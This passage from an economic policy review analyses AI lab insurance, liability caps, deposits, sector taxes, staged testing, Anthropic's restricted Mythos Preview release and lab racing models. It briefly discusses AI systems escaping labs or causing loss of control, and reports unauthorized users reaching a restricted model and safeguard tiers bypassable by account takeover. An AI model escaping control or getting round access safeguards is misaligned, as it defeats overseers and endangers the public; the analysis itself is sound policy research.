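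If the insurer inspects the lab and charges the expected payout, the premium is zero at level 5 and 30 at level 10, so the lab stays at 5. According to Trout, Weil prefers coverage that begins only after the company's own assets run out. The lab would then lose its own assets of 15 first, so it would stay at 5 even if the insurer could not tell the two levels apart.

### When insurers improve safety

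In a December 2025 study, Trout examines when insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

The study's model starts with the care a firm would take if it had good information, could pay all damages and faced no market failures. Real firms depart from that level for reasons Trout calls distortions. Insurance weakens the incentive for care further, because somebody else pays for accidents. Insurers can counter this by inspecting clients, refusing coverage, requiring precautions, funding safety research or lobbying for stricter rules. Insurance improves safety only if these efforts outweigh the effect of the weaker incentive. The potential gain depends on how large the distortions are, because an insurer can't improve on a firm that already takes the right amount of care.

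| Distortion | What insurers can do, in Trout's view |
|---|---|
| The firm cannot pay for all the harm | Charge for part of it in advance, through premiums |
| Safety research is expensive and also helps rivals | Fund it once for the whole industry |
| One firm's accident damages every firm's reputation | Police members, especially if the firms own the insurer |
| Managers ignore rare disasters | Model them and put a price on them |
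| Firms race for market share | Enforce a minimum standard, but not the ideal one |
| Firms with different costs face the same legal standard of care | Little |

Insurance also works poorly for deliberate misuse, harm that emerges decades later, and harm that is widely spread or hard to trace to one firm. These categories include much of what people fear from AI, such as many attacks by criminals and a gradual loss of control.

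Evidence from pollution insurance supports the distinction between large and small risks. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes increased it, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have improved safety. Trout also finds that insurers price dangers reasonably well once they recognize them. But insurers were unprepared for terrorism before 2001 and for business shutdowns in a pandemic.

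Trout concludes that insurers of frontier AI could do a lot of good, mainly by preventing catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, but that the market will not bring this about by itself. Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay is not the main problem. The most commercial coverage any company can buy seems to be about $20 billion, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all pay that themselves. A loss of that size might have bankrupted Anthropic in mid-2025, but it now has more than six times that amount on hand.

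However, the $20 billion figure reflects how much coverage insurers can sell, and a catastrophe could cost far more. A lab that could pay $20 billion would still be judgment-proof for most of a $4 trillion loss. Trout's comparison therefore shows that private insurance would add little to what the largest companies can pay, but not whether they can pay enough.

The law Trout recommends would apply to a few frontier developers and require at least about $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. It would bar labs from using insurers that they own outright and that cover no one else. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. The labs would then have to form a mutual (an insurer owned jointly by its customers), or the government would force insurers to share the risk. A weaker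 law that required $100 million of coverage from many companies for all kinds of harm would achieve little.

Even the stronger law would make labs pay only a small fraction of the expected loss from a catastrophe. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $4 trillion loss is an expected loss of $40 billion a year, but the expected payout on a $2 billion policy at the same odds is only $20 million. At 10 percent of the policy limit, a rate that Trout considers very high, the premium would be $200 million, or half a percent of the expected loss. The insurer would therefore have to reduce risk mainly by inspecting labs and refusing to cover unsafe ones, much as a licensing agency would.

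Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI lab from an unsafe one. They also found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about breaches. Trout answers that insurers can require particular precautions without pricing each lab's risk exactly, and that a mutual insurer could borrow the labs' engineers. That answer is reasonable for known security flaws but weaker for loss of control, because nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough.

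### What insurers covered in 2026

At the end of 2025, Trout listed start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, along with the reinsurer Munich Re, that sold AI insurance for small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers. During 2026, many other insurers moved to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In July, insurers were preparing exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, these exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

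Many insurance policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Some British insurers began to cover AI explicitly, while American ones concentrated on exclusions (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

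These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI, but the labs have the same problem on a larger scale. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic had also given some business partners uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses without limit. Compulsory insurance is meant to protect outsiders harmed by a model, who have no such contract.

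### The nuclear precedent

Insurers also refused to cover nuclear power plants in the industry's early days. The US Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability, and the government agreed to indemnify the operators. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a version of the nuclear system for AI. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer. This liability would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses and to near misses that easily could have.

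A legal cap on liability affects the invented lab the same way as a limit on what it can pay. If the damage is certain, a cap of $13 billion deters the lab as well as full liability for $40 billion would. If the yearly chance of damage is 1 percent, the cap has to exceed $1.25 trillion to deter it. Trout argues that a high enough cap does little harm, because beyond some point a larger bill no longer changes how careful a lab is. That is true of the invented lab, but a cap set to match the coverage insurers can sell would be far too low for a rare disaster.

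In 1975 Congress added pooled coverage, which requires every plant operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant. That gave operators a reason to watch one another, but Trout notes that they did not create an effective system for doing so until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They then founded an institute that inspects plants, and a mutual insurer that accepts only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Labs that shared losses would also have a reason to watch one another, but they might likewise fail to act on it and keep racing.

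Insurance was only partly responsible for the improvements that followed. Operators already had liability coverage from a specialized insurer before Three Mile Island, and the accident still happened. Operators also take the institute's inspections seriously partly because a federal regulator can revoke a plant's license.

Pooling losses would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. After a reactor accident, the other operators can still pay. There are only a few frontier labs, and a disaster that bankrupted one might bankrupt the others too, especially if their models shared a flaw.

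### Deposits paid in advance

A government could instead require a lab to pay a deposit before it trains or releases a model, and refund the deposit if no harm occurs by a set date. For the invented lab, a deposit of 13 would be enough without the subsidy and 25 with it. The state could do this without finding a willing insurer, and victims would not have to compete with the lab's other creditors.

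Economic theory doesn't clearly favor either deposits or insurance. Trout reports that requiring firms to hold assets may work better when firms mainly control how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when they mainly control how bad it is. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI or xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. That may be true of cash a company keeps itself, but a deposit might have more effect if a trustee held it and victims could claim it without years of litigation.

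Neither kind of deposit deters extinction, since the lab would lose the money anyway. To deter the lab, the rules would have to make it forfeit part of the deposit after warning signs or pay a nonrefundable charge. Trout suggests that the state could act as insurer of last resort and charge risk-based premiums, and acknowledges that for extinction this is effectively a Pigouvian tax.

For harm that appears while the lab still exists, the government could use the subsidy as the deposit. It would credit the lab with 2 per unit but pay only after a period without serious harm. One more unit beyond level 5 would then earn the lab 5 in profit and 2 in subsidy but create a one-in-two chance of losing the 10 already credited and *A*. The lab stays at level 5 if half of (10 + *A*) is more than 7, so *A* has to exceed only 4, compared with 24.5 when the government pays the subsidy immediately.

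## Keeping the benefits while holding back dangerous uses

Taxes, caps and liability do not separate a lab's good effects from its bad ones. But a government with two aims generally needs two instruments, a rule usually credited to the economist Jan Tinbergen. If a regulator can tell helpful uses of a model from dangerous ones, it can block only the dangerous ones.

Suppose ordinary use of a new model benefits others by $10 billion a year, while attackers' use does $12 billion of expected damage. A regulator who can only allow or forbid the model should forbid it. But if safeguards can stop 90 percent of the attacks while blocking $1 billion of legitimate work, allowing the model with safeguards brings a net gain of $7.8 billion. The gain remains positive as long as the safeguards stop more than a quarter of the attacks. That threshold rises with the damage, so if the attacks would do $300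 billion of damage, the safeguards would have to stop more than 97 percent of them.

A regulator can try to separate uses by industry, user or date, but separating them during training is harder. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

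### Learning while a technology spreads

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) separates uses by industry. Each sector of its model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes one seem less likely.

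In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula gives the share of sectors that should have switched by each date, for two rates of improvement in the new technology:

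| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Share switched, 2.6% a year | Share switched, 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss is proportional to the chance of a disaster, so each time the chance halves, sectors with roughly twice as much potential damage should switch. Few sectors switch after the early halvings and many more after the later ones, so the best path is slow at first and then speeds up.

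After the first couple of decades, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Its damage grows with its power, so getting stuck with it does more harm, while a short delay sacrifices only a small part of a very large future gain. This holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces, and in sectors where the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

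When sectors should switch depends on the assumptions. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little reason to hurry. If it started 65 percent better, 17 percent of sectors should switch at once in the 2.6 percent case. Waiting also helps because the danger becomes clearer over time, however few sectors use the technology. If a coming disaster took two years to arrive on average instead of 20, sectors would start switching after about 8 years and finish within 12.

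### Taxes and bans by sector

Left alone, firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman correct this with a yearly tax on using the new technology, set separately for each sector:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)*Q* / (ρ − *g*)

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The damage to society is δ and the firm's own share is γ, both relative to the technology's quality *Q*. Dividing by ρ − *g*, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, adds up the damage over future years.

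In one example, society would lose four times the sector's output and the firm would lose twice the output. With the slower technology, the firm would switch in year 29, although year 40 is best. The tax delays the switch until year 40. It starts at 71 percent of the output that the new technology would produce and falls to 12 percent by then.

A uniform tax can delay every sector's switch to AI, but it cannot change the order in which sectors switch. That order depends on firms' own losses, which may be smallest where society's losses are largest. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax high enough to hold those companies back would also hold back every sector whose firms have more to lose, including some whose use of AI is safe for everyone else.

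If the government can't set a tax rate for each sector, it can temporarily ban the technology in the most harmful ones and allow it in the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind always improves on doing nothing, and that adding a uniform tax is better still. In the sector above, a ban until year 40 would have the same effect as the tax. A single end date for many sectors would be too late for some and too early for others, but the regulator needs only a rough idea of which sectors are most dangerous.

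Sector rules suit hospitals, courts and social media companies, which a government can identify and inspect. They do little to stop criminals, who pay no sector tax and ignore bans. To limit the use of AI for hacking and biological weapons, a regulator has to control who gets the model and when.

### Required testing before release

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns by waiting, whereas in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) it learns by beta testing an AI system on a limited group of users. Developers in the second paper are more optimistic about the danger than society is, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each one is.

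A hypothetical example shows how this affects a tax. Suppose a test on 10,000 users is certain to show whether a model is safe, and a smaller test's chance of showing this is the square root of the fraction of those 10,000 users it includes. Knowing the answer is worth $1 million, and each test user adds $100 of expected net harm. The best test for society has 2,500 users. It has a 50% chance of success, so its expected value is $500,000 and its expected harm is $250,000, for a net gain of $250,000. A developer who has to pay for all the harm, but expects only half as much harm as the test would cause, would test on all 10,000 users. Society would then gain nothing, because the expected harm would be $1 million, equal to the value of the answer.

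A tax charged in advance could correct for this optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic developers were. But if the tax depended on their stated beliefs, developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. Limiting the test to 2,500 users avoids this problem because every optimist wants at least that many. After the test, the regulator approves the AI for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this two-stage rule gives the best result in their model. It also works when a developer could not pay for the damage, because it relies on permission instead of money.

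The rule needs a test that the regulator can end. If even the first release is irreversible, as when a lab publishes a model's weights, the regulator can only permit or forbid it. A lab that wants to publish weights can still test the model first on its own servers.

Small tests also miss rare misuse. If one user in a million would attempt a catastrophe, a test on 2,500 people has a 0.25 percent chance of including such a person. Choosing trustworthy testers lowers that chance further. To find such dangers, labs need experts who try to misuse the AI system, a practice called red-teaming. Even if red-teaming finds no problems, it may leave too much doubt, and in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues the regulator can reject a product for that reason alone.

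### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, and withheld it from the public. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this program, Project Glasswing, as a beta test, but Anthropic described it mainly as a head start for defenders. The program could succeed as a test by producing information and still fail as a head start if attackers get similar models before defenders fix their software.

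Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws whether or not anyone had fixed them.

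Fixing flaws was much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on November 2, only 15 more fixes than in early September.

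Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the public part of the ledger listed 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed, so about 4 percent had been fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). This is a fairer measure of the program than dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

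Even 4 percent is low after seven months, and people are the main constraint. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, who then had to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available Claude model.

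A government that wants to subsidize defense would therefore do more good by paying people to check and repair shared software than by paying for more searches. Anthropic took a step in this direction in August with a $35 million fund, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

VulnCheck, which sells security services, also questions how dangerous the flaws were, since attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic. Most may have been of little use to attackers. But attackers would also have exploited few flaws if defenders' head start had worked, so the low count doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were.

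The access tiers that Anthropic introduced in October are the clearest evidence that a lab can treat groups of users differently. The Hacker News reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users vetted for defensive work. They blocked none for users vetted to carry out authorized attacks, and the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as with no safeguards. The protection depends on vetting, because anyone who takes over an account in the attack-testing tier gets nearly everything the model can do.

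### Why weak rules for downstream firms can backfire

Rules for particular uses fall mostly on downstream firms, which adapt a lab's model for customers such as hospitals or banks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that such rules can make products less safe. In their economic model, the lab first sets a product's level of safety, and a downstream firm can then raise it. The lab and the firm share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety, and each pays for its own work.

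In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level, the two split it equally, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Their equations give these results for different legal minimums:

| Minimum for the lab | Minimum for the final product | Safety added by the lab | Final safety | Lab's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
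| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without rules, final safety is 0.50. Requiring the downstream firm to reach at least 0.40 lowers final safety to 0.40, even though the product would exceed that minimum without the rule. The lab knows that the firm must reach 0.40 even if the lab does nothing, so the lab stops its own safety work and the firm does just enough to comply. Any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the two sides share the revenue, unless one of them takes it all.

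A strict minimum safety standard for only the downstream firm raises safety, but the lab leaves almost all the safety work to that firm, whose profit disappears. With minimums for both, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without rules. Each would have liked to promise more safety work if the other did the same, but neither could trust the other's promise until the law enforced it.

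The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products. This is reasonable for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but customers pay little to protect strangers from a biological weapon. The lab would do little about that danger voluntarily, so regulating downstream firms could not displace much of its work. The reason to regulate the lab directly in this case is that downstream firms usually can't do the work themselves.

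It makes sense for the lab to handle the tasks that protect every user, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards and securing the weights. Downstream firms should check how the model behaves in their own setting, because a lab cannot foresee every hospital's procedures. The minimum safety standard for the final product should exceed what firms already achieve and take effect at the same time as the standard for the lab.

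### Where separation fails

None of these methods does much about dangers that arise inside the lab. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it, and developing it harms nobody. A real AI system might escape or speed up research on its successors before any customer has access, and restricting its release does not prevent this. Testing can also create danger, as AISI's July incident showed. Only limits on development, or on how labs use their own AI systems, address these risks directly.

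People can also get around access restrictions. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the program. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic found no sign that its core systems were affected. Because the model was running on servers Anthropic could control, the company could in principle shut intruders out, which would not be possible if someone had stolen the weights.

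Restricting a model's release offers less protection once other companies build similar models, even if the original never leaks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If one does, Anthropic's vetting will still control who uses its own models, but anyone with the rival model could exploit the flaws that defenders have not fixed by then.

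## Predicting whether rival labs will race or hold back

A lab deciding how fast to develop has to consider what its rivals will do. If labs would slow down on their own once the danger was clear, a regulator has little to do. If each lab would slow down only when the others did, the regulator may only need to coordinate them. If each would race regardless of what the others did, only a rule that binds them all will help. Several recent economic models suggest how to tell these situations apart.

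### How much danger it takes to stop a race

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of development, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily, at less than full speed, as researchers and institutions learn to handle stronger models. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Pacing means developing only as fast as the threshold rises.

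A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose that a year of full-speed development adds 50 percentage points to the growth of a firm's own profit and takes 30 points off its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. Profits then grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both pace. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, a firm's future is worth

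1 / (discount rate + hazard − profit growth)

years of its current profit. For two firms that start level at the threshold, this gives:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 15% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

Slowing down together reduces each firm's growth by 10 points, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10 percent. A firm that slows down alone loses 25 points, because its own progress halves while its rival's continues. It will do so only if the hazard is above 25 percent and it is ahead, since the leader's capability determines the hazard. In general, if a firm's own progress raises its growth by α, its rival's progress lowers it by β, and a firm that slows down advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, the two cutoffs are (1 −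 *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard is between them, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but they may still race because neither gains by slowing down alone.

The lower cutoff in this example is very high by society's standards because the firms count only their lost profits. Racing would be the only equilibrium at a hazard of 5 percent, which is far above the break-even of about 1.7 percent in Jones's simpler model. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about society's losses.

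Faster safety research can make restraint possible. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 4 and 10 percent, mainly because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed.

How far the firms have already moved ahead of safety also matters, because the danger continues while they wait for it to catch up. In the 15 percent case, two evenly matched firms will wait if catching up takes less than about 15 months and keep racing if it takes longer. An industry that could have held back last year may therefore be unable to do so now.

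A regulator shouldn't assume that cooperating labs are safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. The 15 percent case meets the conditions for this.

### Why hidden progress favors racing

Firms in the middle range can keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if a lab can build a stronger model in secret. In the example, a firm that races unnoticed for a year gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. Its rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap, so the first firm's profits stay 16 percent higher than in a level race until a disaster occurs.

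Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long a lag between building a capability and deploying it pacing can survive. With the figures above, their formula gives:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% | 5 months |
| 12% | 11 months |
| 15% | 28 months |

Pacing fails at any detection lag if the hazard is below 10 percent, and can hold at any lag if the hazard is at least 25 percent. Near 10 percent, firms gain so little from pacing that even a short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile.

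Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside labs, such as METR, could shorten the lag. At a hazard of 11 percent, METR's delay of nearly four months with Anthropic's July models would be just short enough to make pacing possible. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so disclosure doesn't guarantee pacing. In the model, a hidden capability creates no danger until the firm deploys it, which is wrong for a system that might escape from the lab.

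### When faster detection backfires

In the model above, each firm knows that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for doubt about this in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and only further development creates danger. If both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at or before a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too.

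Now suppose that detection takes time and that a rival may be of a type that never stops. Trust is the chance that the rival is rational and would stop in response. The next table uses the paper's example of an extremely dangerous technology, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing (taking its unit of time as a year), and sets trust at about 8 percent. The values are again in years of current profit:

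| Average time to notice a stop | Stop on an agreed date | Keep racing until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 5 months | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

The second and third columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. When detection takes 3.3 years, a firm does best to stop then too, because waiting for confirmation would mean racing through years of danger. An agreement to stop can therefore hold, although racing forever is also an equilibrium.

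Cutting detection time to one year destroys the agreement, because the loss from waiting for confirmation becomes small enough to make waiting the better choice. Neither firm then wants to stop before the other, so in every equilibrium both race until disaster.

If detection takes five months on average, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough that stopping is better than racing forever. In this example, the harmful range is an average detection time between about 7 months and about 2.3 years.

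Even very fast detection can't fully replace trust. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the chance that two rational firms never stop could be as high as 75 percent in the last row, and as high as 30 percent if detection were instant. If trust rose to 50 percent, the chance would be at most 1.5 percent even if detection took a year. A regulator dealing with labs that deeply distrust each other should therefore be wary of small improvements in monitoring.

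These results also depend on the danger ending when development stops. If the danger continues, a firm compares the proportional gain in profit from another step with

(rise in hazard) / (discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and another step would raise profit by 10 percent and the yearly hazard by 2 percentage points. The firm compares the 10 percent profit gain with the ratio of the added hazard to the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. If the existing hazard is 2 percent, the ratio is 2/12, or 17 percent, so the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 30 percent, the ratio is 2/40, or 5 percent, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. In their other model, a higher hazard encourages restraint because waiting lets safety catch up and ends the danger. A regulator therefore needs to know whether labs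 believe waiting would make them safe.

### Why one lab needs a stronger reason to slow down than the industry does

Gan roughly estimates the pressure to race, using the same 18-month development period and hazards as the earlier analysis of delay. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Finishing development earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

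Let *V* be the total hazard removed when every lab slows its research enough to arrive a month later. Whether one lab will slow down alone follows in three steps:

1. Each of the *N* labs creates an equal share of the hazard. A lab that arrives a month later removes only *V*/*N*.
2. The delay costs the lab *r*, its monthly discount rate, and part of its chance at the prize. That lost chance costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of the lab's expected value. Here κ measures how much a head start helps, and π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
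3. The lab slows down only if *V*/*N* is greater than *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that *V* must exceed:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A common rule delays every lab equally, so no lab's chance of winning changes. The industry as a whole counts all of *V*, and its hurdle is only *r*.

In Gan's main scenario, *r* is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and the prize makes up half of the industry's value. If one of three evenly matched labs arrives a month late, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. The prize is worth 1.5 times the lab's expected value, so the lab loses 2.5 percent of that value. Adding 0.25 percent for discounting and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of 8.25 percent. A month's delay must therefore remove 33 times as much hazard to persuade one lab to wait alone as to justify a common rule.

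### What the race costs in Gan's scenario

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Development period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
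| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the one that is best for the labs. It leaves out customers' losses from delay and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it may not be best for society.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than the common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule would bring.

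Racing labs also respond to safety rules by going faster, which offsets some of the rules' benefit. If a rule makes every lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, they put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave none for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their research. For the same reason, Gan doubts that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would slow the race.

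These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 percent only "for the sake of example". Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose the value that makes three labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, as the scenario assumes. The model therefore can't show that the prize is what drives real labs, because Gan's choice of κ makes the prize account for whatever speed the other two forces don't explain.

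Halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 percent. When κ is 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Zhang and colleagues found that rivals release frequently, which suggests that leads fade faster than this today. But the first lab to automate AI research might gain a more lasting advantage.

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends partly on the order of the calculation. Removing the advantage of arriving early closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan does this first, but only 39 percent if Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates. The average is 65 percent. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and a lab's hurdle is about 7 times the industry's instead of 33. The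 common rule still does better, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.

Labs won't choose the scenario's 50 percent research share at any value of κ if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the neglected hazard alone push them beyond it. That share also can't be an equilibrium if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months. If development is that fast and κ stays at 0.075, the labs race even harder.

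In Gan's model, labs race faster when there are more of them, assuming that the hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect a loss from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

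The labs in Gan's model choose their research shares once for the whole period, so they cannot respond if a rival speeds up. This rules out the threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's work, and partly explains why a voluntary pledge fails in Gan's model. Real labs can watch each other and respond, so Gan's hurdle is better evidence of how strongly labs are tempted to cheat than of whether an agreement would fail.

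### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, the race would end, even with no limit on speed, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. The labs would then work from the same frontier, so moving faster would not improve a lab's chance at the prize. Each lab's research would also raise the danger at every other lab, so no lab could disregard most of the hazard as another lab's problem. The hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 0.25 percent, the same as under the common rule.

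Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short:

- Labs publish late. With κ at 0.075, a four-month head start still multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.35.
- They can keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The hazard in Gan's model comes from AI that escapes human control, so the model also leaves out attackers who might use the findings. The AI Futures Project's plan to make labs publish part of their research would limit these problems, but most of the race would remain.

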